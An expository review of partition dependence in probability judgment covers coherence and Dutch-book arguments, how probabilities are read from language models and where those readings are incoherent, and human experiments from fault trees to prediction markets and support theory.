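# Partition Dependence in Language Model Probability Estimates

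## Partitions, coherence and how a model's probability is read

Partition dependence is a change in an event's judged probability caused only by how the possibilities are divided. It is a known bias in human judgment, and researchers have since looked for it in language models because people and software increasingly act on these models' probability estimates.

The question "Will Sunday be the hottest day of the week?" has two possible answers, while "Which day will be the hottest?" has seven. A person who knows nothing about the coming weather and treats each answer as equally likely would give Sunday a probability of 1/2 under the first wording and 1/7 under the second, even though the event is the same. Psychologists call this equal share, 1/n for each of the n outcomes a person has in mind, an ignorance prior. The example comes from *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, a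 psychology paper which reports that people's estimates lean toward the ignorance prior suggested by the wording.

A partition divides all the possibilities into outcomes, exactly one of which will occur. The seven days form a partition (ties aside). So do "Sunday" and "some other day", where "some other day" merges six of the days into one outcome, and so do weekend and weekdays. The weather is the same whichever partition is used.

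### Coherence and the sure-loss argument

In probability theory, an event's probability does not depend on the partition. *Interpretations of Probability* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002) gives an elementary version of the standard axioms, which Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933. It has three axioms: no probability is negative, the whole set of possibilities has probability 1, and if A and B cannot both happen, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B). The third axiom is called additivity. Complementarity follows from these axioms, because an event and its negation exclude each other and cover every possibility, so P(A) + P(not A) = 1. By the same reasoning, the probabilities across any partition sum to 1. A set of probabilities that obeys these rules is coherent.

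Suppose a judge is asked the yes/no question about each of the seven days in turn and answers 1/2 every time. Each answer satisfies complementarity, since 1/2 and 1/2 sum to 1, but the seven answers sum to 3.5.

The classic argument for why coherence matters is about betting. Suppose a judge who gives an event a probability of 0.40 will buy or sell, for 40 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked language models about future stock returns and report a real case, one of the more incoherent they saw. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to the return landing in one range, 0.3833 to its landing in the neighbouring range, and 0.8167 to its landing in either. If a judge trades at these prices, a trader can buy the two single-range tickets for $0.7833 and sell the "either" ticket for $0.8167. If the return lands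 in one of the ranges, the trader collects $1 and pays out $1; if it lands elsewhere, no ticket pays. In both cases the trader gains 3.3 cents and the judge loses the same amount.

Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes a theorem that one exists against any set of prices that breaks the axioms, and a converse theorem that none exists against prices that obey them, given suitable limits on the bets. The statistician Bruno de Finetti introduced the word "coherent" for degrees of belief that are safe from a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the largest profit a trader could guarantee per dollar staked, which is about 1.1 cents here. They prove that this profit equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent set. In the example, moving each of the three probabilities by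 about 0.011 makes them coherent, and no smaller adjustment is enough.

The argument has limits, since a judge can refuse to bet, and a trader who took the opposite side of every ticket would give the judge a sure gain. No one can trade against a language model's forecasts, so the "profit" is only a measure of their incoherence. Philosophers still dispute whether exposure to a sure loss is enough to make a person irrational. The argument needs little defence in the case of partition dependence, though, because the fault is plain. A judge who gives Sunday a probability of 1/7 under one wording and 1/2 under the other will sell a Sunday ticket for 14 cents and buy it back for 50.

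### Why ignorance does not select a partition

Coherence forbids giving both answers about Sunday, but it does not determine which one to keep, because the axioms do not specify starting probabilities. An old proposal for choosing them is the principle of indifference, which John Maynard Keynes named in 1921. Under this principle, if there is no known reason to favour one of several alternatives, all of them have equal probability. The principle works well in some cases. For example, if a prize is behind one of three doors, the chance of choosing the right door is 1/3.

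But the principle needs a list of alternatives, and the same state of ignorance fits many lists. In a well-known example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 foot long, and we want the probability that the next cube's side is at most half a foot. Spreading probability evenly over length gives 1/2. But we can also describe the cubes by the area of a face, which runs from 0 to 1 square foot. A side of half a foot corresponds to an area of 1/4 square foot, so spreading probability evenly over area gives 1/4. Doing the same over volume gives 1/8. The event is the same in all three descriptions, and nothing in the problem favours one of them.

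One possible solution is to apply the principle only to the finest partition, which has the most specific outcomes. Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, explains why this seems to work for a pair of tossed coins and why it fails elsewhere. With tossed coins, "one head" splits into heads-tails and tails-heads, and the four resulting outcomes are equally likely because of what we know about tossing. If the two coins lie in a collector's display case, that knowledge doesn't apply, and the collector may well have wanted to show both sides. Lengths and colours also have no finest partition, because any interval can be divided again.

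The physicist Edwin Jaynes made a more ambitious attempt, requiring that equivalent versions of a problem receive the same probabilities and looking for the one assignment that stays the same however the problem is restated. The Stanford Encyclopedia counts this as progress where such an assignment exists. In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel argues that Jaynes's method fails to resolve Bertrand's paradox, the older problem from which the cube factory derives, and that the general principle of indifference remains refuted. Norton instead gives up additivity for complete ignorance. He argues that someone who knows nothing should treat "A", "B" and "A or B" alike, which no additive probability can do unless all three are zero.

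Whichever of these responses is right, ignorance alone does not determine which partition to use. The answer 1/7 does seem better than 1/2 for Sunday, but that is because we know each day of the week has roughly the same chance of being the hottest. The fault in a partition-dependent answer is therefore that it changes when only the list of possibilities changes, whether or not the judge started from the wrong list.

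### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

Probabilities are coherent when they are consistent with one another. They are calibrated when, over many cases, they match how often events happen, so that 70 percent of the events given a probability of 0.7 happen. They are accurate when they are close to the truth. A set of probabilities can have any one of these properties without the other two.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, use a fair coin to show that probability judgments can be coherent but inaccurate. A judge who gives heads 0.6 and tails 0.4 is coherent because the numbers sum to one, but heads will come up in only half of the tosses. Andrews and Sarkar give a more extreme example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent, yet against whom no Dutch book exists.

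A forecaster can be calibrated without being coherent. Suppose a forecaster answers two questions about each day of every week: whether it will be the hottest day of that week, and whether it will not. Exactly seven of the fourteen weekly questions have the answer "yes" (one of the first kind and six of the negated kind). A forecaster who gives every question a probability of 1/2 is therefore perfectly calibrated, even though the probabilities of the seven days sum to 3.5 rather than 1 and don't distinguish one day from another. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, make the general point that a constant answer can achieve a calibration error of zero, and add that calibration depends on both the forecaster and the set of questions. In this example, the same forecaster is badly calibrated if the seven negated questions are removed,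 because it gives a probability of 1/2 to an event that happens one time in seven.

A forecaster can be accurate without being coherent. Every week, for example, a forecaster might give 0.9 to the day that turns out hottest and 0.05 to each of the other six. The right day always gets the highest probability by a wide margin, but the seven probabilities sum to 1.2, and the events given 0.9 happen every time. The forecaster can be incoherent only because the accuracy is imperfect. Zhu and Griffiths point out that probabilities that match the true frequencies exactly are always coherent, and they cite a proof that for every incoherent set of judgments, some coherent set is closer to the truth. In this example, cutting each 0.05 to 1/60 would produce such a set.

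A forecast can be coherent and calibrated without being useful. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, note that a system could always answer 1/3 when asked about one of three labels and 2/3 when asked about its negation. It would pass all their coherence tests, but its answers would give no information about the particular case. A coherence score is therefore useful only alongside a measure of accuracy.

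### Three ways to read a model's probability

With a person, one asks for a number. With a language model there are several ways to get one, and they can disagree.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each token it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To get a first-token probability, the experimenter asks a question, adds an instruction such as "Answer with one word: yes or no", and reads the probabilities at the point where the answer would begin. Li and colleagues did this with Qwen3.8-27B, a model whose weights are public. They took the 100 most likely tokens, added up the probabilities of all those that spell "yes" in any capitalization, did the same for "no", and divided each total by the sum of the two. If the "yes" tokens hold 0.60 and the "no" tokens 0.20, the reading for "yes" is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. The division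 hides how much probability went to other words, so careful experimenters record that too. That amount was small for most questions. But for questions of the form "is it either B or C?", which are the ones that matter for merging outcomes, "yes" and "no" together held less than 0.8 of the probability in about 30 percent of cases.

Token probabilities also depend on the preceding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each model's answer fixed and changed only the prompt before it, across five open models and four sets of questions. The average score, based on all the tokens of the answer, was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. An experiment on partitions must therefore hold the rest of the prompt constant, or it may measure this effect instead.

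A verbalized probability is a number the model writes in its reply. Some commercial models offer no other readout. One of the models in *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (2026) exposes no token probabilities, so the experimenters could only ask it for a likelihood from 0 to 100. Written numbers tend to be coarse. When Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B for probabilities of "yes" and "no", its 960 replies took just eight distinct values, and 0.95 and 0.05 made up 70 percent of them. Such rounding could hide a small effect of grouping, and an effect that looks large could be a single step between two commonly used values.

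This model's probabilities violated complementarity in opposite directions depending on how the experimenters read them. On pairs of questions asking whether a label applies and whether it does not, the probabilities of "yes" should sum to 1. The first-token probabilities summed to about 0.74 on average, and the verbalized ones to about 1.05. A finding about "the model's probability" therefore has to specify how that probability was read.

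A decision model returns a probability for each allowed answer and writes no text. Li and colleagues study one example, Jev, which the company TypeSafe released in September 2026. A user gives Jev a description of a case and a question. For a yes/no question, Jev returns the probability of "yes", and for a choice question, it returns a distribution over the options the user has listed. Jev outputs these probabilities directly, so there is no need to choose a method for extracting them, but they can still be incoherent. TypeSafe does not promise that answers to separate questions will be consistent with each other, and Li and colleagues found that they are not. When they asked about each of three labels separately, Jev's probabilities summed to 1.14 on average.

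### Why a single list cannot reveal the error

Jev's choice probabilities always sum to one, as do first-token probabilities after the division described above. Both sums follow from arithmetic, so they are not evidence of coherent judgment. Matta and colleagues tested one model on 1,500 factual questions, letting it answer each question sixteen times and grouping the answers by meaning. When they asked the model to state its confidence in the answers one by one, the total for a question differed from one by about 5 on average. When they instead used the share of the sixteen attempts that gave each answer, the total was exactly one, as shares must be. These shares were still inconsistent across related questions. In 31 percent of cases, the model had more confidence on a two-step question than on its second step alone, with the first step already answered.

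The same holds for partitions. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to options A, B and C, but assigns 0.6 and 0.4 when the options are "A or B" and C. Each list sums to one, so only comparing them reveals that the probability of "A or B" has fallen from 0.8 to 0.6. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) reports cases where merging options lowers their total probability in decision models that answer questions about images.

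Li and colleagues built their test from such comparisons. For a case with three possible labels, they asked which label applies and then, for each label, whether it applies, whether it does not apply, and whether one of the other two applies. Under the axioms, for example, the probability of "B or C" must equal the probability of B plus that of C, and A must have the same probability in the yes/no question as in the list. The test does not require knowing the correct label, so it also works for events that have not happened yet. Jev's answers to identical requests differed by 0.012 on average, so a gap between two groupings means little unless it is clearly larger than the gap between two repeats of the same question.

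## Experiments on people: judgments drift toward equal shares

Researchers who study partition dependence in people usually show two sets of participants different groupings of the same possible outcomes. A person who saw both groupings could notice that they describe the same event and make the two answers agree. If the two sets of participants are otherwise alike, a difference between their average answers comes from the grouping.

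### Removing branches from a fault tree

In the oldest of the main experiments, *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. The tree had seven branches for why a car won't start: insufficient battery charge, a defective starting system, a defective ignition system, a defective fuel system, other engine problems, mischief or vandalism, and "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cases in which a car fails to start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Other participants saw a pruned tree, with three of the major branches missing.

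On the pruned tree, "all other problems" includes every fault from the three missing branches. By additivity, it should gain all the cases those branches would have received, and the surviving branches should keep the numbers they had. To use invented numbers, if people who see the full tree give 40 cases to the three branches and 5 to "all other problems", people who see the pruned tree should give 45 to "all other problems".

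College students and garage mechanics both fell well short of this and were insensitive to what the tree left out. Among the mechanics, the number of cases under "all other problems" rose only about half as much as it should have, and the cases that should have made up the difference went to the remaining branches. A drift toward equal shares would produce this pattern. A judge who divided the cases evenly would give "all other problems" 14 cases on the full tree. On the pruned tree, which has four branches, the same judge would give it 25 and raise each remaining branch to 25.

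Fischhoff and colleagues also tried the opposite change, presenting a single branch as two, and people then judged that kind of fault to be more important. Adding detail to the tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects, so the number of branches seems to have mattered more than the amount of text in them.

But the pruning result has other possible explanations. A person who doesn't see "ignition" may not think of it, or may not be sure whether a fault belongs under "all other problems" or under one of the named branches. A person may also trust that whoever drew the tree listed the important faults. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested these three explanations, which they call availability, ambiguity and credibility. They varied how believable the cover story was, and separately observed which causes people could think of and how they sorted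 them. They concluded that failing to think of missing causes was a broad threat to such estimates, and that ambiguity added to it in some cases.

### Two wordings of the same question

Fox and Rottenstreich avoided most of these difficulties in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003) by changing only the wording of a question, without leaving out any possible outcomes. One version presented two outcomes by asking whether Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the week, while the other presented seven by asking whether the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. Both versions name Sunday, and everyone knows that a week has seven days.

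In their first study, 94 people answered three such questions. One was about the weather, one was about a university women's lacrosse title, and one was about whether General Motors would gain more in a day than any other stock in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies. The original report was brief, but Ding and Feldman (2025) collected its figures in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*. Under the many-outcome wording, 49 percent of answers matched the equal share 1/n, compared with 19 percent under the two-outcome wording. Answers of 1/2 made up 8 percent under the many-outcome wording and 19 percent under the two-outcome wording.

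Fox and Rottenstreich also tested whether the many-outcome wording just makes any event seem less likely. They asked 42 other people whether the warmest day of the week would fall on a weekday or at the weekend. Equal shares again give 1/2 under the two-outcome wording, but counting days gives 5/7, or 71 percent, so the many-outcome wording should now raise the estimate. The mean estimate was 0.72 under the many-outcome wording and 0.61 under the two-outcome wording. The medians hardly differed (0.71 and 0.69), but 55 percent of people gave 5/7 under the many-outcome wording, compared with 23 percent under the other.

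In two further studies, participants knew something about what they were judging. In one, people estimated the range in which their own score would fall within a group whose members they knew something about. In the other, 73 people read part of a recommendation letter that described a job applicant as cheerful, bright and hardworking but somewhat set in her ways. They knew that the company would make offers to 10 of 100 applicants. Their median estimate of the probability that she would get an offer was 0.40 under the two-outcome wording and 0.23 under the many-outcome wording, so a relevant description did not cancel the effect.

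In the last study, participants made a choice instead of giving a number. They could take $10 for certain, or receive $50 if a named stock gained the most in the Dow that day. The bet is worth more than $10 on average only if the stock's chance exceeds 20 percent. With a probability of 1/2 it is worth $25, and with 1/30 it is worth $1.67. Of the 74 people who read the two-outcome wording, 23 percent took the bet, compared with 11 percent of the 70 who read the other wording. This evidence is weak because the difference was significant only in a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in just the predicted direction.

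Grouping also changes people's judgments of conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened. In *Partition–Edit–Count*, Fox and Levav found that irrelevant information, small changes in wording and the grouping of events all influenced people's answers to such problems. They propose that people list the outcomes, cross out those that the new information excludes, and count what is left. Someone who has the seven days in mind and learns that Monday was not the hottest would raise the probability that Sunday was the hottest from 1/7 to 1/6. Someone thinking only of "Sunday" and "not Sunday" would stay at 1/2, because the new information excludes neither outcome.

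### A replication with 603 people

The original samples were small, and small studies often overstate effects. Ding and Feldman repeated most of the work as a registered report, in which reviewers approve the hypotheses and analysis plan before data collection. They recruited 603 Americans through Prolific, a paid-survey website. They left out the study about scores because the original report didn't describe that study's methods in enough detail. They also replaced the lacrosse team and put IBM in place of General Motors, which had left the Dow. Each participant answered every question, in random order and with the same kind of wording throughout.

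The table gives their results for the five probability questions in percent, with the two-outcome wording first in each pair. The last column is Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two means by the spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. For the weekday question, d is negative because the predicted difference is in the opposite direction.

| Event | Equal shares | Mean answers | Median answers | Cohen's d |
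|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50 / 14 | 31.9 / 26.7 | 23.8 / 15 | 0.25 |
| Michigan wins the lacrosse title | 50 / 14 | 27.7 / 25.1 | 20 / 15 | 0.15 |
| IBM gains the most in the Dow | 50 / 3 | 19.8 / 18.0 | 10 / 5 | 0.08 |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 50 / 71 | 56.8 / 66.9 | 60 / 71 | −0.48 |
| K.T. gets a job offer | 50 / 10 | 59.9 / 47.5 | 70 / 50 | 0.40 |

All five differences run in the predicted direction, but the evidence is clear only for Sunday, the weekday question and the job offer. The lacrosse difference is significant in a test that compares the ranks of the answers (p = 0.021) but narrowly misses significance in one that compares the means (p = 0.075). The difference on the IBM question is not significant in either test, and the bet on IBM showed no effect. 21.0 percent of participants chose the bet under the wording that should have made it more attractive,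 and 23.8 percent chose it under the other wording.

Most of the effects were smaller than in 2003. The original values of d, which Ding and Feldman had to estimate from incomplete statistics, were 0.55 for the first three questions combined, 0.87 (in absolute value) for the weekday question and 0.47 for the job offer. Only the job-offer effect was consistent with its original size.

The shifts were smaller than they would have been if everyone had answered with the equal share that the wording suggests. In that case the two groups would have differed by 36 points on the Sunday question, but they differed by about 5. The weekday answers moved 10 points out of a possible 21, the job-offer answers 12 out of 40, and the IBM answers 2 out of 47. So people lean toward equal shares, by an amount that varies greatly from question to question, but few simply adopt the share the wording suggests.

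Ding and Feldman call the replication "mostly successful" because three of the four studies supported the hypothesis. They counted the first study as a success because two of its three questions supported the hypothesis, and they acknowledge that they chose this threshold after seeing the data. The FORRT replication atlas lists the outcome as "mixed" in its entry on *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*. Both labels fit the results, which show a real effect on stated probabilities in some settings but do not establish an effect on choices.

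Many participants seem to have counted the stocks or days without prompting, which would leave the wording little to change and may explain why the IBM question failed. Ding and Feldman measured how many people answered within five percentage points of 1/n. On the IBM question, 41 percent did so under each wording, though the margin is generous there because any answer from 0 to 8 percent counts as a match for 1/30. On the Sunday question, 34 percent did so even under the two-outcome wording, and 48 percent did under the other. Ding and Feldman suggest instead that financial questions may be less open to the effect. Their data include only one financial question and one financial bet, both about the same stock, so they cannot separate the two explanations.

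Ding and Feldman's design may also have weakened the effect. Their participants answered everything in one session, whereas Fox and Rottenstreich used different people for each study. Among participants who saw the IBM question first, the means for the two wordings were 21.9 and 13.9 percent. This difference was significant on the rank test, even at a stricter threshold, but not on the test of means. The other participants showed no difference. Ding and Feldman conclude that order probably mattered very little, since the ranges of uncertainty for the two groups overlap. That is a reasonable reading of an exploratory comparison, but answering several similar questions may still make people less sensitive to the wording.

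Ding and Feldman also asked each participant for both the probability that the event would happen and the probability that it would not. On average the two answers summed to about 100 percent, except on the IBM question under the many-outcome wording, where the total was 93.5. For the job offer the totals were 100.9 and 98.0, even though the two groups' estimates of K.T.'s chances differed by 12 points. People can therefore satisfy complementarity within a wording and still be partition dependent across wordings, just as a single list of probabilities can sum to one despite containing the error.

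### Knowledge and expertise

In five studies, Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found a bias toward equal shares, both for separate events and for continuous quantities divided into ranges. In two of the studies, the bias shrank as people knew more about the subject, as we would expect if people use equal shares because they have nothing better. Fox and Clemen suppose that a typical judge starts with equal probabilities for all the listed events, then adjusts them too little.

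Fox and Clemen's fifth study found the bias even among leading specialists in decision analysis, the field that develops methods for eliciting probabilities from people. Expertise in handling probabilities has not been shown to affect the size of the bias, but knowledge of the event in question has. The garage mechanics, who knew a great deal about cars, still moved too few cases to "all other problems".

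In three studies, See, Fox and Rottenstreich (2006), in *Between Ignorance and Truth*, controlled what people knew by showing them a series of objects, such as coloured shapes, in which some attributes appeared more often than others. Participants then judged how likely each attribute was. Their answers fell between the frequency they had observed and an equal share, which is one divided by the number of values the attribute could take. If half the shapes were red and there were four colours, for example, the judged probability of red would fall between 1/2 and 1/4. Participants who were more confident in what they had learned showed less bias, except when the equal share was especially salient.

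In the replication, the wording had a larger effect on the job-offer question than on the questions about Sunday's weather and IBM's share price, even though participants had more relevant information about K.T., whose letter they had read. This may be because the right partition was less obvious for the job offer. People know that a week has seven days, but an applicant with a good letter is not interchangeable with the other 99, and only 16 percent of participants gave an answer near 1/10 when the wording did not suggest it. Knowing how the possibilities divide may reduce the effect of wording as much as knowing about the event does.

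Grouping also seems to affect experts when they choose between options rather than estimate probabilities. Ding and Feldman describe work by Feng and colleagues, who grouped job applicants by a criterion such as gender, nationality or university. People then chose a more varied set of applicants on that criterion, and so did experienced human-resources professionals. However, findings of this kind have not always replicated. In a well-known experiment, people choosing sweets spread their choices over the bowls in which the experimenters had grouped the sweets. Reichelson and colleagues could not reproduce this in three experiments with 300 people, but a later registered report by Li and Feldman did. These results concern choices, so they are only indirect evidence about probability judgments.

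### Money at stake

Survey participants lose nothing by giving careless estimates, and they may not report what they believe. *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (2025) explains the effect by modeling a person who holds a fixed belief but reports something closer to equal shares, partly from a preference to remain noncommittal. Markets are a useful check because traders with wrong probabilities can expect to lose money to traders with better ones.

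Sonnemann, Camerer, Fox and colleagues (2013), in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, looked for the effect in prediction markets. People in these markets trade claims that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so the prices can be read as probabilities. In the laboratory, 192 people traded claims on financial, sports and weather outcomes. The experimenters divided the range of possible values for each outcome into four intervals. They merged the two lowest intervals for one trading group and the two highest for the other, so each group traded three claims.

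A summary of the study in The Journalist's Resource gives the prices of claims on the temperature in Münster, Germany. In the group where the upper intervals were separate, the claim on 20 to 23.9 degrees Celsius traded at 0.354 and the claim on 24 degrees or more at 0.496, a total of 0.850. In the group where they were merged, the claim on 20 degrees or more traded at 0.707. Anyone with access to both groups could have bought the merged claim and sold the two separate ones for a guaranteed profit of 14 cents per dollar of payout. But the groups traded separately, so no one could make this trade and close the gap.

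On average, the separate claims together cost more than the merged one by 0.267 for financial quantities, 0.229 for sports and 0.149 for weather. If each of the three claims in a market had an equal share, the split pair would be worth 2/3 and the merged claim 1/3, a gap of 0.333. The actual gaps were 45 to 80 percent of that, proportionally larger than most of the shifts in the replication. The largest gap was in finance, which counts against the idea that financial judgments are less susceptible to the effect.

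A longer experiment in 2006 gave similar results. Over several weeks, 456 people bet on how many games teams would win in the National Basketball Association (NBA) playoffs and how many goals teams would score in the football World Cup. *Psychology Influences Markets*, Caltech's account of the research, gives the example of the Miami Heat. Some participants could bet on 4 to 7 wins or on 8 to 11 wins, while others could bet only on 4 to 11. Individual participants' probabilities for the separate ranges added up to more than the probability of the merged range, by a median of 0.20 for basketball and 0.15 for the World Cup.

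The other two data sets came from existing markets, where the researchers could not choose the partition. The first covered 153 markets on four economic indicators, run by Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs for well-informed traders with a good deal of money at risk. The prices predicted the indicators adequately but were biased toward equal probabilities for all the traded ranges. The second covered 6.3 million starts by racehorses between 1992 and 2001. Bettors generally overrate long shots, and they overrated them more in races with fewer horses. Partition dependence would explain this, since the equal share is 20 percent in a field of five and 9 percent in a field of eleven, so bettors would overrate a horse with a 5 percent chance more in the smaller field.

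The horse-racing evidence is weaker than the experiments. A horse is more likely to beat four rivals than ten, so the comparison is fair only between horses with the same actual chance of winning. Small races may also differ from large ones in other ways. Sonnemann and colleagues reply that a specialized theory might explain any one of their four sets of results, but that no alternative explains all four. This argument depends on the assumption that all four have a common cause. The two experiments don't need that assumption, because the researchers set the partitions themselves.

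Incentives do not remove the effect, at least where no one can trade one grouping against another. It is harder to say whether they reduce it, because none of these experiments compared paid and unpaid judgments on the same questions. The two studies of the bet on a stock come closest. Fox and Rottenstreich paid some randomly selected participants according to their choices and found an effect, while Ding and Feldman paid everyone a flat fee and found none. If incentives caused this difference, they strengthened the effect instead of reducing it. It is more likely that the original result was weak.

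### Ranges in place of single numbers

A judge who does not know which partition to use could give a range instead of a single number. For Sunday, "between 1/7 and 1/2" would cover both equal shares and could stay the same whichever wording the question used. In two studies reported in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, Smithson and colleagues (2009) asked people without special training for a lower and an upper probability. The answers were still partition dependent, so the whole range shifted with the grouping.

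Giving ranges did help some judges, who widened them to take in both partitions when the suggested one conflicted with the correct one. Smithson and colleagues conclude that ranges may suit conflicting or ambiguous information about partitions better than single numbers do. A wider range shows that the judge is unsure how to divide the possibilities, which a single number would not show, but it does not make the judgment more accurate.

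### Could the list itself be evidence?

The experiments so far rest on the assumption that the grouping carries no information about what will happen, but a participant may reasonably think it does. Whoever drew the fault tree presumably gave the common faults their own branches, and whoever divided the temperatures in Münster presumably split the part of the range where the result was likely to fall. If so, the list contains information from someone who may know more than the participant. When a participant uses that information, the change in the answer is not caused only by how the possibilities are divided.

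An example with invented numbers shows how much this could explain. Suppose a trader thinks that a hot week and a mild week are equally likely, and that the chance of a temperature above 20 degrees is 0.9 in a hot week and 0.6 in a mild one. The trader also believes that the organizers have seen a forecast, and that they split the upper range 80 percent of the time when it is for a hot week and 20 percent of the time when it is for a mild one. Otherwise they split the lower range. A trader who sees the upper range split should raise the probability of a hot week from 0.5 to 0.8, which gives a 0.84 chance of more than 20 degrees. A trader who sees the lower range split should lower it to 0.2, which gives 0.66. Both traders are coherent, but their estimates differ by 0.18, which is more than the gap of 0.143 in the Münster market.

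The two-wordings experiments partly answer this objection, because the questioner doesn't choose the list of outcomes. A week has seven days whoever asks. On the weekday question, the two-outcome wording lowered the estimate, and this was the largest effect in the replication. If "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day?" hints that Sunday is special, the same form of words would have to hint that one event is likely and another is unlikely. However, the shift was only 5 points on the Sunday question, where it is hardest to read anything into the wording.

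Fox and Clemen considered whether participants were giving the answers they thought the experimenter wanted. They report that this cannot fully account for partition dependence, and neither can the older explanations of the fault-tree result, which are that people forget what is not listed or are unsure what a category includes. Participants in See, Fox and Rottenstreich's study had even less reason to rely on the list of categories, because they had observed the frequencies themselves, but their answers still moved toward equal shares.

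Markets with known results offer another test, because prices can be compared with outcomes. In the markets on economic indicators, prices were systematically too close to equal, which would not have happened if traders had correctly used whatever information the bank's choice of ranges carried. At least part of the shift there was therefore an error, even if traders were right to give the ranges some weight. In horse racing, nobody chooses the number of runners as a hint about a particular long shot, although the reservations about that comparison still apply.

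The objection still largely applies when an experimenter divides an unfamiliar quantity into ranges without explaining the choice, as in the laboratory markets. The gaps found there are among the largest in this literature, and some may reflect reasonable inference from the ranges. To separate this inference from a bias toward equal shares, an experimenter could choose the boundaries at random in front of the participants. Participants would then have no reason to treat the ranges as a hint, but a bias toward equal shares would still affect their estimates.

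## Explanations of the human effect and what each predicts

Psychologists have three main explanations for these results. One is that people lean toward giving each outcome they have in mind an equal probability. In support theory, the probability people give an event depends on how the event and its alternatives are worded. In sampling accounts, people recall or imagine a few cases and count them. All three explanations fit much of the human data, but they make different predictions about what happens when someone merges two outcomes or names the parts of one.

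Suppose a weather forecast justifies a probability of 0.30 that Sunday will be the hottest day of the week. A judge might divide the possibilities into two outcomes (Sunday or some other day), three (Sunday, Saturday or a weekday), or seven (one for each day). A coherent judge would answer 0.30 each time.

### A pull toward equal shares

If people start from equal shares and adjust too little, as *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* proposes, their answer is a compromise between 1/n and what the evidence supports. The simplest compromise is a weighted average:

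p = (1 − w)s + w/n

Here s is the probability that the evidence supports, n is the number of outcomes in the partition, and w is the weight, between 0 and 1, that stays on the equal share. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* describes a linear model of this kind as consistent with complementarity, subadditivity and partition dependence. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) adds two more terms, because a person's answers to earlier questions also affect the current one. A study that asks the same person about several groupings in a row may therefore mix partition dependence with carryover bias.

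With w = 0.3, the judge gives Sunday a probability of 0.36 in the partition of two, 0.31 in the partition of three and 0.25 in the partition of seven. An equal share above 0.30 raises the answer, and one below 0.30 lowers it.

The formula also gives a rough way to measure w. When two wordings suggest different partitions, subtracting one answer from the other cancels s and leaves w times the difference between the equal shares. Dividing the observed shift by the difference between the equal shares therefore gives an estimate of w. The estimates range from about 0.04 on the IBM question, where many people seem to have counted the stocks unprompted, to 0.80 for financial claims in the laboratory markets. Even allowing for such counting, this range is too wide for w to be a fixed property of human judgment.

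The pull can also act on odds, the ratio of an event's probability to the probability of its negation. In that case the judge multiplies where the linear form adds:

odds = (1/(n − 1))ʷ × (s/(1 − s))¹⁻ʷ

The first ratio is the odds of one outcome among n equally likely ones, and the second is the odds that the evidence supports. With w = 0.3, Sunday gets 0.36, 0.31 and 0.24, so the two forms are hard to distinguish in this example. They differ much more for rare events. If the evidence supports a probability of 0.01 and the judge thinks of two outcomes, the linear form gives 0.157 and the odds form 0.039. The linear form also gives some probability to an event that the evidence rules out, while the odds form leaves it at zero.

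Neither formula specifies whether the pull affects what people believe or only what they report. *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* assumes that it affects only the report. The person balances closeness to the belief, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another), against entropy, which is highest when all outcomes have equal probability. If the divergence is taken from the report to the belief, each reported probability is proportional to s¹⁻ʷ. This is the odds form for any two options on a list, since single options have equal shares.

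### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler set out a different approach in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory people judge descriptions of events, and each description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that the judge sees for it. If S(A) is the support for description A, the judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A rather than B) = S(A) / (S(A) + S(B))

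Two descriptions of the same event can have different support. If an event A consists of two parts, B and C, the later version of the theory, which Rottenstreich and Tversky published in 1997, requires that

S(A) ≤ S(B or C) ≤ S(B) + S(C)

The first inequality means that naming the parts of an event never lowers its support. An unpacking effect occurs when naming them raises the judged probability. The second inequality means that the parts have at least as much total support when people judge them separately as when they judge them together.

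*Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment* (Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai) recounts an example from the 1997 work. One group of people judged the probability that a trial would not end in a guilty verdict. Another group judged the probability of either a not-guilty verdict or a hung jury, and its median estimate was higher. Support theory offers two explanations. The longer description may remind people of the hung jury, which they had overlooked, or it may make that outcome more salient.

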